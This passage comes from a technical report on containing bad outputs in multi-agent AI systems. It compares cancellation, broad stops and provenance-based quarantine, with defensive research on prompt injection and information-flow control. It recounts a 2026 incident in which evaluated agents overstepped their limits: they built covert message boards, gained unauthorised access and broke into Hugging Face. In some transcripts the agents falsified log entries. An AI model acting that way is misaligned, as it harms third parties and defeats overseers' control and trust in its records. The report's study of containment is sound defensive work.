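| A2A | one task at a time | the agent tries to cancel it, with no guarantee |
| MCP | a request or a task | the receiver may ignore the request |
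| LangGraph | one run or several | the run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| AutoGen | a run or the whole runtime | interruptible tools stop; others finish |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | a run that is streaming its output | interruptible tools stop at their next pause; others finish |
| Semantic Kernel | a group of cooperating agents or the runtime | agents that already have a message continue |
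| CrewAI | nothing directly; it has time and step limits | checks run only after the action |

The only way to force a tool to stop is to kill the process that runs it. AutoGen can do this for programs that execute code, and an operator can do it for an MCP server.

Khan proposes a separate gate between the agents and the outside world. Every outside action must be admitted by the gate, which blocks all further actions from a run once that run is cancelled. In tests, the gate prevented every failure found in the six frameworks and added about one millisecond per write. It works only if no tool has another route to the outside.

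These failures matter most when the action in progress is a large payment, but they explain little of the leakage in the Airlock tests. Khan puts the damage from a failed cancellation at that one action, and the downstream readers would keep running even if the stop command always worked.

### Would earlier alerts be enough?

Supporters of stopping only the source can reply that the method fails because alerts come late, and that better detectors would raise alerts before anyone reads the bad output. The smart-home result at the early alert supports this reply, but the workflow tests show that detectors would have little time to do this.

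Of the 42 A2A runs, 21 used the early alert setting, which in the workflow tests raised the alert a median of 0.93 seconds after the bad output. Under cancellation, 12 of the 42 runs were clean, so at least nine of the early-alert runs leaked. Those alerts came too late, because every leaked action came from an agent that had read the data before the alert. When the output was blocked instead, all 21 early-alert runs leaked. A detector would have needed to react in well under a second to make a difference.

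Xie and colleagues found similarly rapid spread in other systems. In LangGraph, with a coordinator passing messages to all the workers, a planted error had reached most of the system by the second message step. In two frameworks where agents broadcast to one another, the error reached most of the system within three steps. The schedule of checks can also add delay. G-Safeguard waits until the end of a round to check, but agents within a round take turns and read earlier replies, so some may have used a bad reply before the first check.

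Airlock's built-in detectors detect tasks that exceed their permissions or time limits. In a separate test, they caught 35 of 36 such faults, typically within 0.2 seconds. They would miss a wrong price because it breaks neither kind of rule.

Faster detection also helped less when contamination was actively spreading. At the highest rate of spread, the permission detector reacted 136 milliseconds after the violation, about seven seconds before the scheduled alert, but rejecting the source's output still failed to prevent leaks in all ten runs. Stopping the whole team prevented leaks in all ten but kept only 54% of the healthy work, compared with 99% in the main comparison.

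Checking each message before delivering it, as the claim filter does, is the surest way to make alerts early. Across three frameworks, the filter kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on its settings, and 88% to 93% of runs produced a usable result without the error. Xie and colleagues also tested a guard that judges whole messages, which preserved much less legitimate work. It kept the error out in 79% of runs, but only 11% produced a usable result without the error.

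The filter had to block false claims to be effective. When it could detect them but not hold or return them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The filter delays every message, whether or not anything is wrong. Successful runs took an average of 150 to 218 seconds with the filter, depending on its setting, compared with 92 seconds when agents only reviewed their own replies. These filtered runs also used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

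When attackers presented a false claim as an urgent security fix, about 23% of LangGraph runs still ended with the error in the final result, even on the strictest setting. By the time anyone notices such an error, other agents have already used it, so it is too late to stop the agent that wrote it.

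## Stopping everything, or every action with outside effects

Once other agents have used a bad output, an operator can stop the whole system instead of working out which agents used it. Every task then waits until someone finds the fault, including tasks that had no contact with it. A milder response lets all the agents keep working but blocks every action with outside effects. Neither response requires a provenance record or an alert that names the right agent.

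### The case for stopping everything

After a late alert, any response narrower than a full stop depends on a list of the agents that read the bad output, and a provenance record includes only the reads it logged. Suppose a second purchasing agent in the example copied the wrong price from a spreadsheet that the log doesn't cover. The record wouldn't link that agent to the fault, so an operator who relied on it would let a second wrong order go out. A full stop would hold that order too, even if nobody knew about the spreadsheet.

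The two mistakes also differ in how easily the operator can correct them. An operator who halts a task by mistake can usually restart it an hour later, but nobody can recall a payment that a fraudster has spent or undo a command that has damaged a machine. If one missed reader could cause such harm, losing a day's healthy work to prevent it may be reasonable.

A full stop is also simple, because the operator can order it without analysis and verify it by checking that nothing is running. To verify a narrower response, the operator must confirm that every hold is in place and that every agent still running is unaffected.

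Some results from the Airlock tests support this case. In the stress test with 63 agents, where nearly every run leaked, the central log was typically 30 to 90 seconds behind events, but the sites still confirmed most control commands within about 40 milliseconds. An order to stop everything would not have had to wait for the log, though Zhan and colleagues did not test one there. When alerts named only a symptom, some runs leaked because the controller started from the wrong task, a mistake that does no harm if everything stops. Airlock also has a built-in broad stop. A site that loses contact with the controller holds all new and pending outside actions once its lease, a time-limited permission to operate, runs out.

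### Three ways to stop broadly

Broad stops differ in what the operator has to know and in what keeps running:

- Halting the whole workflow ends every task in the job. Zhan and colleagues did this on A2A by cancelling all the tasks and on LangGraph by cancelling the run.
- Halting all planned downstream tasks stops everything that comes after the suspect's task in the workflow's plan. The operator needs the plan but no log. The plan shows which tasks might use the bad output, rather than which ones have.
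- Blocking every protected action leaves all the agents running and holds only their payments, device commands and similar actions. The operator has to control every route by which such an action can leave the system, but doesn't need to know who read what.

Agents that choose their own next steps may have no complete plan, so an operator can't always tell which tasks are downstream. Routes to the outside are usually easier to list, because the operator set up most of them and they are fewer than the exchanges between agents.

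In the purchasing example, halting downstream tasks also stops invoice filing if the plan lets that task check invoices against the price table, even though it never opened the table. Only payroll then continues, which keeps 30 of the 61 healthy units, about as many as blocking all protected actions does.

### What broad stops cost in tests

Zhan and colleagues tested all three kinds, again with alerts that named the true source.

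| Response | System | Runs without a leak | Kept work (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel all tasks | A2A | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Cancel the whole run | LangGraph | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| Halt all planned downstream tasks | Airlock's runtime | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | Airlock's runtime | 54 of 54 | 65% |

Cancelling everything also prevented every leak in 16 further runs on A2A and LangGraph in which tainted tasks actively spread the contamination.

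The 0% for a full stop follows from how the researchers counted, since a cancelled task can't finish. An operator could restart the work afterwards but would have to repeat some of it. The clean runs need more explanation, because Khan found that cancelling a task often leaves its current action running. In these workflows, agents had issued very few of the preventable actions when the alert came, and a cancelled task could not issue the rest. A full stop would probably let more actions through in a system where many agents are in the middle of a payment or a file transfer.

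Halting the planned downstream tasks kept less work than any other response tested on Airlock's runtime, and the share kept fell to 25% at the highest rate of spread. Halting also needed the most control messages, a median of 34, compared with seven for blocking all protected actions and 12 for full quarantine. A broad stop can therefore be complicated to carry out, at least when the control software has to reach tasks one by one.

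The loss from blocking protected actions depends on how much of the legitimate work ends in a protected action. The smart-home service included an automation agent that switched two devices every five seconds and never read the corrupted schedule. In an average run without containment, it issued 13 commands when the alert came early and 10 when it came late. Blocking all device commands reduced both figures to zero, stopping the work of an agent that had no connection with the fault.

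Meanwhile, the assistant kept answering users from the corrupted schedule. It gave an average of 45 tainted answers per run after an early alert and 33 after a late one, the same as with no containment. Halting the whole workflow would have stopped the assistant too. The choice between the two stops therefore depends on whether the wrong answers do enough harm to justify losing the right ones.

The main advantage claimed for a full stop is that it blocks leaks through unlogged channels, which a narrower response could miss. These tests could not show that advantage because Airlock's runtime passed all data between agents through its own logging software. Responses based on the provenance record also prevented every leak in the 54 runs, and they kept more work than a full stop did.

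All the figures for broad stops in multi-agent systems come from this one preprint. The nearest independent result is the AgentDojo test in which aborting a single agent at any suspicious text more than halved its success rate on users' tasks while under attack.

### The Hugging Face incident as a containment decision

OpenAI had to decide how much to stop in the summer of 2026, when its models broke into systems at Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. It published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines what the agents did, mainly between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's response was outside the scope of METR's investigation, so the only account of what the company stopped is its own.

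OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they used a package repository, from which they could install software, as an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | No stop reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags network scanning, which responders trace to an evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
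| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator access to the repository | Takes the repository offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | A rebuilt repository comes online | Resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Newly started agents build another board, and some break into Hugging Face | None, as the company has not yet noticed |
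| 19–20 July | An alert leads to evidence that links the agents to the break-in | Stops the evaluation, blocks it from running anywhere and cuts outbound network access |
| 23–29 July | The investigation continues | Shuts down the whole family of models involved |

The decision of 27 June is the easiest to criticise. Responders already knew that agents in the evaluation were using the repository as a message board. Stopping the run would have wasted computing time and delayed the result, but no customer was waiting for the result and OpenAI could have repeated the run. The technical report doesn't explain why the staff advised against a stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act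 on them.

A stop in June might still not have prevented the break-in, because a broader stop in July didn't. OpenAI says it kept the repository's storage, rebuilt the service, removed a credential that agents had shared, and blocked the paths they had exploited. Zhan and colleagues instead describe the repository as wiped. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

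The rebuilt repository had closed some old routes, but two causes of the behaviour remained. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the agents while the earlier board existed. It also gave the new agents the same kind of task, and some of the tasks appear to have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from that group. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, so they had no reason to change the model or the tasks before restarting.

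METR found that more than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours of its first message. Roughly 1,200 eventually used it, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, and OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in a week later.

The incident is therefore weaker evidence for broad stops than it first appears. A full stop protects others while it lasts. If the operator then restarts the same model on the same tasks without finding out why the agents misbehaved, new agents can do the same, even though none of the old tasks are still running.

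### How the stop widened after 20 July

OpenAI stopped the work in stages. On 20 July, it halted the evaluation and initially denied outbound network access to all workloads in that research environment. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of models were shut down. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version, which had been getting little traffic.

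An operator can easily verify a full stop only if it knows everything that could be running. OpenAI needed nine days to reach the last known version of the model, although it owned the computers and had mobilised staff from across the company. The search would probably be harder for an operator whose agents run on other companies' servers.

Restarting was also slow. OpenAI decided separately for each workload whether it could resume, and set conditions on network access, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically. A broad stop can therefore keep destroying or delaying legitimate work long after the operator has contained the fault.

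OpenAI's account of its response gives no figure for the work lost to these stops, whether in computing time, delayed evaluations or abandoned research. The number of agents gives a rough idea of the scale. METR reports that the evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which used the main board. Stopping the evaluation during the attack would have halted many agents that had never used that board, though some of them may have been cheating in other ways.

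OpenAI has since extended its monitoring software to more of its research. The software examines agents' reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Teams that receive a page are now expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and tools to halt them by type of agent or task.

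The new rule requires someone to justify continuing, so staff no longer have to prove harm before they stop work. But every false alarm they can't resolve in half an hour now stops some legitimate work, and OpenAI does not report how often that happens. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, leaving ample time for a pause. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company now knows what to look for.

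Half an hour is short compared with an attack that unfolded over several days, but in the smart-home service, the next wrong command followed the late alert within seconds. An operator of fast-acting agents would have to let software impose the stop and check afterwards whether the alarm was false.

### Readers that no log shows

The incident also gives some evidence of how completely an operator can trace who communicated with whom. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used roughly $400,000 in free model credits, mostly because the transcripts were too long for people to read.

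They recovered most, but not all, of the activity. Another board had been active about five hours before the main one began. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the repository, and METR considers this plausible but did not examine it closely. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them an agent had falsified some entries, in what appeared to be small tests.

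An operator who must act within minutes will usually have less information than investigators who arrive weeks later. The logs of July 2026 were not provenance records built for containment, and records built for that purpose might have captured more. However, they could only have covered the channels their designers had in mind, and nobody had intended the repository to carry messages. An agent that works to evade containment undermines any response based on a record.

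Channels can also go unlogged without any misbehaviour. A person may paste one agent's answer into another agent's prompt, or two agents may use an outside service that keeps its own memory. As Zhan and colleagues note, shared message boards and shared stores of credentials provide no record of which agent influenced which. Without that record, the operator must choose between cancelling one agent and shutting down the whole deployment. After a late alert, cancelling one agent is likely to leave some of its influence uncontained, so a full shutdown looks better than it would if a record existed.

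The argument supports halting the workflow more strongly than it supports blocking protected actions. A block works only on routes the operator controls, and the agents in July reached the internet by routes that OpenAI had not intended to leave open. Once agents have found an unguarded route, the operator has to stop the agents themselves.

The argument also sets no limit on how much to halt. If a missed reader could be anywhere, it could be in another workflow, another department or a customer's system, and the same reasoning would justify halting those as well, though nobody applies it that far. An operator who chooses a full stop has judged that unlogged reads are likely enough inside the workflow to justify halting it, and unlikely enough outside it to leave everything else running. That judgment requires estimates of how likely a missing channel is and how much harm could pass through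 it, and the argument provides neither.

### Stopping a service that outsiders use

OpenAI's July stops mainly affected its own research, but a full stop in August 2025 affected other companies. It came after an attacker obtained access tokens that Drift, a sales application from Salesloft, used to connect to customers' accounts with other services. These included Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data between about 8 and 18 August. As with a suspected AI agent, the companies had to decide what to do about a suspect component with access to many systems, though no AI agent had misbehaved.

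On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token that connected Drift to Salesforce, without first sorting affected customers from unaffected ones. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesforce (2025) described the possible exposure as limited to a small number of customers. If so, most customers who lost their connection had lost no data. However, Larsen and colleagues described data exports from numerous companies, so the share of unaffected customers is uncertain.

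Even this stop was too narrow. Salesloft had indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were not affected, but on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also obtained tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the application as potentially compromised. On the same day, Salesforce disabled its connections to all Salesloft products until further notice, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft*.

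Limiting the response to customers with evidence of theft would have left the attacker with more working tokens, which supports stopping broadly when the extent of a compromise is unknown. The benefit is hard to measure, though, because the only misuse of the email tokens that Google reported took place on 9 August, before any of these stops. The wider revocation removed a remaining risk, but nobody can say whether the attacker would have returned to use the tokens.

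The loss to customers is no clearer. After the first revocation, Jones reported in The Register that administrators had to re-authenticate their connections between Drift and Salesforce. After 28 August, they could not reconnect at all until Salesforce lifted the block. Larsen and colleagues do not estimate how much sales work customers lost or had to do by hand. Salesloft and Salesforce could count the tokens they revoked, but they could not directly measure the lost work, which was spread across their customers' businesses.

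## Quarantining everything the suspect output reached

If an operator can find out which tasks read a bad output, the rest can keep running. Full quarantine pauses every task that read the output, directly or through another task, and holds everything those tasks have produced. It depends on an accurate record of which tasks read which outputs, and it treats all the paused tasks as affected.

### Earlier versions in databases and operating systems

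Databases have the same problem when a malicious transaction writes bad values and later transactions use them. Identifying exactly which records are damaged takes time, and the damage spreads in the meantime. In 2001, Peng Liu and Sushil Jajodia proposed multi-phase damage confinement. The database first blocks access to everything that might be damaged. This stops the spread at once but loses some legitimate work until later phases release whatever was blocked by mistake.

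The purchasing system could do the same by holding everything its agents had written since the wrong price table appeared. That would stop payroll and invoice filing too, but only until someone confirmed from the log that neither had opened the table.

Tracing can also run backward, from a symptom to its cause. King and Chen used a tool called BackTracker to do this for computer intrusions in 2003. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) group it with methods that build attack graphs from an operating system's audit logs. They describe its core as dependence analysis, or working out which events depended on which earlier ones.

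An operator of AI agents may need to trace both forward and backward. Tracing forward from the suspect output shows what to quarantine, but if the alert contains only a symptom, someone has to trace backward first to find the output that caused it.

### How a provenance record identifies tainted work

The runtime that Zhan and colleagues built tracks what agents read without relying on the agents to report it. Agents never hold the keys to the messaging system or the devices, so every read, message and outside action must pass through a control program on the host computer, which logs it. Each host keeps an ordered log and sends it to a central coordinator, which combines the logs into one graph. The coordinator matches a file written on one host with the same file read on another by using an identifier computed from the file's contents.

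When an alert names an origin, the controller follows the graph forward. With X₀ as the set of origins and u → v meaning that v used u, the rule is:

taint(v) ⇔ v ∈ X₀, or there is some u → v with taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

This formula defines tainted data. Using a source spreads taint only if the source was already tainted when it was used. The arrows represent data and session links, but not authority links.

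The order of events matters, as an invented log for the purchasing example shows:

| Time | Logged event | Newly tainted |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The support session reads an early draft of the memo | nothing |
| 10:00 | The research agent writes the price table | the table |
| 10:06 | The memo task reads the table | the memo task |
| 10:07 | The purchase order task reads the table | the purchase order |
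| 10:09 | The memo task writes the final memo | the memo |
| 10:12 | The support session reads the final memo | the support session |
| 10:15 | The alert names the price table | nothing |

The controller starts with the table, finds its two readers, and then finds the session through the memo. The session's answers before 10:12 remain clean, although it had already read a draft by then. If the session had never opened the final memo, it would not be tainted at all. Payroll and invoice filing don't appear because neither read anything on this path.

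The rule compares times logged on different computers, so their clocks have to agree closely. Zhan and colleagues assume they agree within a limit. If the clocks differed by more than the gap between two events, the controller could mistakenly place a tainted read before the fault and leave the reader running.

### What full quarantine stops

Full quarantine is Airlock's default response. The controller doesn't have to calculate the best place to intervene, so it can act as soon as the trace reaches a running task. It pauses the task, withdraws the task's permission to send anything out, and holds every tainted file version and pending action.

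In the purchasing example, this response pauses the order, the memo and the support session, and withholds the price table and the memo from new readers. It kept 45 of the 61 healthy units.

Airlock's full quarantine holds files and actions permanently, whereas Liu and Jajodia's method has a later phase that releases what it held by mistake. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting people approve repaired files after an incident, but they leave this to future work.

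### How full quarantine performed

Zhan and colleagues found no leaks under full quarantine in the 42 runs they compared with A2A, or in the 54 runs that compared responses on Airlock's own runtime. Full quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work in both comparisons, which used the same workloads. Blocking all protected actions kept 65%, and halting all planned downstream tasks kept 38%.

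Pausing the tainted tasks may have been unnecessary in many of these runs. In a lighter version, the controller held tainted files and actions but let the tasks continue. This version also prevented every leak in the 54 runs, kept a median of 94% of the healthy work, and needed seven control messages instead of 12. A running agent can keep spreading the fault, which is the reason to pause it, but the researchers didn't test the lighter version at the highest rate of spread, where pausing should matter most.

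They had also expected quarantine to contain fewer faults as control commands took longer to arrive. In simulation, this happened in the cross-team workflow but not in the random workflows.

Tracing saves little work once most tasks have read something tainted. When tainted tasks were actively spreading the contamination at the highest rate, quarantine still prevented leaks in all ten runs, but the share of healthy work it kept fell sharply to 54%, the same as stopping the suspect agent's whole team.

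Suppose 10% of the entries on a shared board are tainted and an agent reads r entries chosen at random. The chance that it reads at least one tainted entry is roughly 1 − 0.9^r, which is 41% for five entries and 88% for 20. Everything the agent writes after reading one is tainted too, which raises the tainted share for the next reader.

Services that answer users are especially exposed because each turn of a conversation draws on the earlier ones. In the meeting-room tests, full quarantine stopped every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alert. But when the fault was in the top-level plan, which the assistant had read, users got no answer to any of the six questions they asked it.

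The loss was much smaller when only one room's agent had read the wrong booking. That agent issued an average of 1.8 lamp commands, compared with ten when nothing was wrong, because the controller held the rest. The other rooms completed all 20 of their scheduled lamp changes, and the lobby continued as planned.

In the smart-home service, the automation agent had never read the corrupted schedule, so under quarantine it still issued all ten of its remaining commands after a late alert. Quarantine therefore preserves work well when the system has separate branches, but poorly when everything passes through a single plan, conversation or shared board.

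No other research group has tested full quarantine on AI agents. The perfect record also depends on accurate alerts and complete logs.

### Reading something is not the same as being influenced by it

The main objection to full quarantine is that it treats exposure as proof of harm. An agent may open a file with one wrong entry and use only the other entries, or notice the mistake and ignore it.

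In the document revision with three commercial coding agents, the controller marked 11 of the 22 board entries as tainted because of exposure alone. Zhan and colleagues do not report how many of the 11 contained an error. In each of the three incidents that the outdated copies caused, the controller proposed a single hold on a pending publication.

An agent that opens a bad file to correct it still counts as a reader. The incidents in this test did not close when agents repaired the text, and the controller recalculated its response 23 times during the repairs. Airlock also links an agent's successive tasks within the same request, so a later task can become tainted without using anything from the earlier one.

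The excess is easier to measure with the meeting-room assistant, which got five of its six answers right when Airlock let it keep answering. Quarantine blocked those five correct answers to prevent one wrong one.

Exposure is still a sensible basis for a first response, because an operator can log what a language model received but cannot easily tell what it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as still an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that when a model combines data from several sources, its output carries all of their labels.

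*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) proposes a narrower definition, under which taint spreads only if the content causally contributes to the new data. The contribution is explicit when fragments of the content reappear, and implicit when the content leads the agent to produce something that doesn't repeat it. Under this definition, the support session's answers about prices would be tainted, but not those about delivery times. However, the definition helps operators only if they can reliably detect the contribution.

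### Letting agents declare what they used

The simplest way to narrow a quarantine is to have tasks declare which of their inputs they used. In Airlock, if a task does this, the record links it only to those inputs. Otherwise, the record links it to everything it received.

Declarations work well for an ordinary program, because its developer can read in the code which inputs it uses. A language model can't be sure which inputs influenced it, and it may have followed a note that it doesn't mention. An agent under injected instructions might also conceal what it read. If the purchasing agent failed to declare the price table, the wrong order would go out despite the quarantine. Zhan and colleagues don't measure how much work declarations save or how often they are wrong.

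### Labels tracked inside one agent

Software can instead control what the model sees. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for this called FIDES, which labels each piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. If an ordinary agent reads one untrusted email, the untrusted label spreads to the whole conversation, and a strict rule then bars the agent from any consequential action.

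FIDES prevents this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then use a tool to forward the contents without reading them. If the user wants a summary, a second model with no access to tools reads the email and stores the summary in another variable.

Some tasks require the main model to learn something, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, before it can choose the next step. The second model is then allowed to return only yes or no, which is too little to carry an injected instruction. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

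To show how much legitimate work is lost, the table gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. In the middle column, labels spread to the whole conversation.

| Environment | No checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Workplace chat | 93% | 20% | 48% |

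The average across the four environments fell from 84% to 42% when labels covered the whole conversation, and to 50% with FIDES, so hiding data in variables recovered only a small part of the loss. In return, no attack succeeded with the checks on, once the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

Some of this loss is unavoidable because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the chosen rules forbid. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model at the time. Current models would probably lose less than GPT-4o did.

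*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, another system that tracks data inside one agent. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. The paper reports that CaMeL prevents nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance".

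That result may not carry over to less predictable work, since Li and colleagues found that few AgentDojo tasks require an agent to change its plan. Another limit is that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features inherited from Python make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow.

Both systems follow data only within one agent, but they could make a quarantine across several agents more precise. Suppose a coordinating agent passes the price table to the purchasing agent without opening it. A runtime that received the coordinator's internal labels could leave the coordinator running and pause only the purchasing agent. Zhan and colleagues consider such systems complementary to Airlock but did not test them together.

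FIDES mainly protects the agent's choice of action. The labels would not correct a wrong price hidden in a variable before the ordering tool receives it. Like the added caution that Peigné and colleagues studied, FIDES also prevents the agent from completing some work every day, whether or not there is an alert.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Researchers have also tried to measure influence inside the model. *GIF* (2026) describes a method that slightly changes the model's internal representation of each part of the input and measures how much the probabilities of the next output change. If they barely change, that part carries little information into the result.

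These influence measures can fail when the model is confident. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sightline* that the measures contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen output. As p approaches one, the measured influence falls towards zero, even if the input determined the answer. A purchasing agent that copies a price from a table with near certainty might therefore appear not to have used the table.

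Removing an input and checking whether the answer changes has a different weakness. If the wrong price appears in both the table and the memo, removing only one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test wrongly rules out both as the source. When Xu and colleagues tried this method on duplicated content, it scored between 54 and 69 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

Their own tool, Sightline, uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its text. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention to it. But a model may attend closely to something it doesn't use, and an input that gets very little attention can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, then sets its threshold to miss no more than a chosen share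 of real influences.

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 groups of related repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the inputs that did have an effect, Sightline correctly cleared 44% to 66% of those that did not. In a test with an AI agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

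The results only partly support the objection to exposure. In these programs, most inputs did affect the output, so treating every reader as affected would usually have been right for a single call. It would probably include more unaffected outputs for an agent with a long conversation or a shared board behind it, since much of what the agent has read is irrelevant to any one task. Sightline checks whether an output used a document, but the support session's answer might use the memo without using the wrong price.

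A 1% miss rate can also add up. If a wrong price passes through three agents and the misses are independent, the chance of losing track of it is about 3%. The promised rate is an average and holds only when new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. Calls made during an incident involving an attacker may not.

Sightline can examine a call after it has happened, in 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. It also works with commercial models whose internals are hidden, by running the recorded text through an open model. An operator could therefore quarantine every reader of the suspect output first, then use Sightline's estimates to decide what to release, much as Liu and Jajodia proposed for databases.

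FLOWSEAL, a system for preventing agents from disclosing private records, works in a similar order. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) explains that FLOWSEAL first assumes the agent may have used every record it encountered. A checker then compares the outgoing text with those records to decide whether it may leave. Because the checker has the original records, it can also detect paraphrases and coded references. Checking for wrong prices would be harder, since the checker would need a way to determine which price is right.

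### When the alert names only a symptom

Everything so far assumes that the alert identifies the true origin. If it identifies only a symptom, the operator has to choose where to start the quarantine. Airlock traces backward from the symptom and ranks the possible causes.

In simulation, this ranking put the true origin first in 37% of cases and among the top three in 97%. On real machines, the symptom itself always ranked ahead of the true origin. With only one symptom and no outputs known to be correct, every possible cause has the same evidence against it, so the controller ranks the causes by their distance from the symptom, which is zero for the symptom itself.

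Tracing forward from the symptom catches every wrong action only if they all lie downstream of it. In all nine runs with a corrupted top-level plan, some did not, and they leaked through other branches. These runs tested the selective cut, a simpler version of it, and the lighter form of quarantine. They did not test full quarantine, but it follows the same forward trace and would have missed the same branches.

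In the purchasing example, suppose a customer complains about a wrong answer and the alert points to the support session. Quarantining forward from the session pauses only the session, and the wrong order still goes out. Starting from the memo as well doesn't help, because the order never depended on the memo. To stop the order, the operator has to go back to the price table and quarantine forward from there.

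Zhan and colleagues suggest starting from several candidates at once, but they did not measure how much legitimate work this would stop, which could be a lot. If the memo had also used a staff calendar that payroll reads, the calendar and the price table would be equally far from the complaint. Quarantining everything that reads either one would stop payroll too, leaving only 15 of the 61 healthy units, all from invoice filing. Evidence of correct work could narrow the choice. If payroll's results were known to be right, the calendar would be a less likely cause.

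### Finding the entry point in the code

Finding the immediate source may not explain how the bad data entered the system. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to help human analysts find the point of entry after an attack. They define the point of entry as the function call in the application's code that first brought in the malicious content.

Agent logs are usually too coarse for this. They might show that an agent consulted its knowledge base, but not which function loaded the document. In one incident, the research assistant GPT-Researcher produced a false report. The log pointed to the knowledge base, but that still left 1,518 calls in the code that could have been responsible, and checking them by hand would have taken hours.

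Origin connects the log to the code in three steps:

1. It analyses the source code and maps how data can flow from every function call to the rest of the program.
2. It sorts the program's functions by what they do, such as receiving requests, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling prompts. Developers have to label between 2% and 9% of the functions to make this possible.
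3. The analyst asks which data could have flowed between two of these groups, picks out the likely start and end points, and then asks for the exact paths between them.

The first query reduced the part of the map that the analyst had to consider to between 6% and 36% of its full size. Cai and colleagues tried the tool on eight attack incidents in five open-source applications:

| Application | Attack | Entry point found |
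|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | injected instructions | a web search result |
| GPT-Researcher | poisoned knowledge base | a document being loaded |
| Quivr, a chat assistant | poisoned memory | a chat message |
| Quivr | poisoned knowledge base | an uploaded file |
| Quivr | injected instructions stored in the knowledge base | a web page |
| aider, a coding assistant | injected instructions | a code file |
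| MetaGPT, a team of software agents | injected instructions | a specification file |
| SWE-agent, for software repairs | injected instructions | a GitHub issue |

The analyst narrowed the search to a single entry point in all eight incidents, and it was correct each time. Of three existing code analysers, two failed on every incident and the third succeeded on only one, even when Cai and colleagues told them where the attack had started and ended. The MetaGPT case is the closest to the problem of shared outputs, because an attacker had altered a file that one agent wrote and another then used as its instructions.

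These are good results, but the researchers tested their own tool on a small number of incidents. They measured how much of the map an analyst has to inspect, not how long an investigation takes. Queries took less than a tenth of a second on average, but a person still had to read the log and interpret the results. That makes Origin too slow for deciding what to hold in the first seconds after an alert. It could help an operator decide later which holds to lift and which file to remove before restarting the work.

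Origin also covers only applications in which the code fixes the order of steps. If a language model decides each step as it runs, the source code alone usually can't show which tool brought in the bad data. Cai and colleagues leave such agents to future research, so operators of these agents still need a record made during the run. That record must be trustworthy, but Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-protected logs in the 71 works they surveyed.

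## Letting affected agents work on while blocking their protected actions

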